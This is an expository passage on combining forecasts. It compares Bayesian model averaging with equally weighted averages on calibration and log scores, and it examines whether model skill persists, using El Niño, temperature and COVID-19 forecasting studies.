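A weighted combination can be less accurate than the simple average and still provide a better probability distribution. Suppose BMA's errors have a standard deviation of 1.1, and its forecast distributions have the same standard deviation. The simple average's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, but its forecast distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 because the forecaster used the spread of the models as the uncertainty.

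| Forecast | Actual error | Stated error | Outcomes within 90% interval | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 1.1 | 1.1 | 90% | −1.51 |
| Simple average, spread of the models | 1.0 | 0.5 | 59% | −2.23 |
| Simple average, spread from past errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90% | −1.42 |

BMA easily beats the second forecast on the log score, even though BMA's errors are larger. The third forecast beats both. It keeps the weights equal and uses the record only to estimate the size of the combination's past errors. Comparing BMA only with the second forecast can therefore make the benefit of a realistic spread look like a benefit of the weights.

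The Canadian temperature study used the fairer benchmark, a normal distribution around an equally weighted mean. This had almost the same CRPS as BMA, although BMA's intervals were narrower. Zhang and colleagues compared BMA with the simple average only on the error of the central forecast. Their BMA probabilities that the sea temperature index would be more than 0.5 °C above normal were reliable when pooled across all seasons and lead times, but this doesn't show whether equal weights with a fitted spread would have been just as reliable.

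BMA also doesn't guarantee good calibration for every event. In the El Niño study, when the forecast probability of a winter index below −0.5 °C was 0.3, the index fell below that threshold about 80% of the time. The 80% figure is uncertain because it comes from only a few winters, but the forecasts clearly gave these cold events too little probability.

In the US COVID-19 test, the trained median's upper quantiles were better calibrated than the equally weighted median's, but its lower quantiles were slightly worse. Both methods combine the teams' forecasts one quantile at a time, so their intervals tend to be about as wide as a typical team's. Both methods' forecasts of deaths were generally too narrow. A mixture of the teams' distributions would have widened when the teams disagreed, but extreme forecasts would have affected it more.

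### Whether past skill lasts

Weighting models by skill relies on the assumption that those with the best records will continue to do best. That assumption failed for COVID-19 cases during the Delta and Omicron waves. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the US hub to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score. JHUAPL-Bucky followed a similar course in the Omicron wave of January 2022. The trained combination was giving these models more weight just as their forecasts got worse.

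A simple calculation shows how persistent skill has to be. Suppose the best weight for the first of two models averages one half and varies from season to season with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between the best weights in successive seasons is $r$. The extra error variance is proportional to the average squared distance from the best weight, which depends on how the forecaster uses the last season:

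| Weight for the new season | Average squared distance | If $r$ is 0.3 | If $r$ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.04 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Last season's best weight | 0.08(1 − $r$) | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| Moved a fraction $r$ from one half toward last season's best | 0.04(1 − $r^2$) | 0.036 | 0.014 |

Reusing last season's best weight beats equal weights only if the correlation between the best weights in consecutive seasons is above 0.5, even when the forecaster knows exactly what last season's best weight was. Shrinking that weight toward equal weights by the right amount helps at any positive correlation, but the gain is small when skill is unstable. At a correlation of 0.3, it removes only 9% of the extra error that comes from using equal weights instead of the best ones.

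Ray and colleagues used the outcomes to calculate which weights would have been best each week. These weights were only weakly correlated from one week to the next, which they regard as the central difficulty for trained combinations. The ideal weights did much better than the trained combinations, so a large improvement is possible in principle, but a forecaster would have to predict which models were about to do well.

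The group of forecasters also changes. For many months, the trained combination for US cases did well with the help of a model called LNQ-ens1. That model stopped contributing in June 2021, and its weight shifted to Karlen-pypm shortly before the Delta wave. When a team leaves, a simple average loses one forecast among many, but a combination that relies on that team's record also loses much of the information behind its weights.

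New model versions cause similar problems. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that CFSv2, which came into operation in 2011, predicts El Niño significantly better than its predecessor. Scores from the old version would have understated the new version's skill. Hindcasts provide a record for the new version, but the observations behind them also change over time. CFSv2's hindcasts have a modest cold bias before 1998, when far fewer observations were available to start the model from. Zhang and colleagues had to correct this bias before treating the 29 years as one record.

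Recorded outcomes can change after the forecaster has scored the models. Health agencies revised some COVID-19 counts substantially, and Ray and colleagues warn that the models' relative performance can look very different after such revisions. They fitted their weights only to the figures available at the time. Fitting weights to the revised figures in a test gives trained methods an advantage that no forecaster could have had.

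Skill may persist more within certain conditions than overall. CFSv2 was strong in spring and weak in midwinter, and a single weight for the whole year would not have reflected the difference. For epidemics, Ray and colleagues suggest weights that depend on recent trends, so a model that does well in growing outbreaks gets more weight while cases are rising. But dividing the record leaves fewer outcomes for each condition. If cases were rising in half of a 40-week record, the forecaster has only 20 weeks to estimate the weights for the next wave, and many of those weeks come from a single wave.
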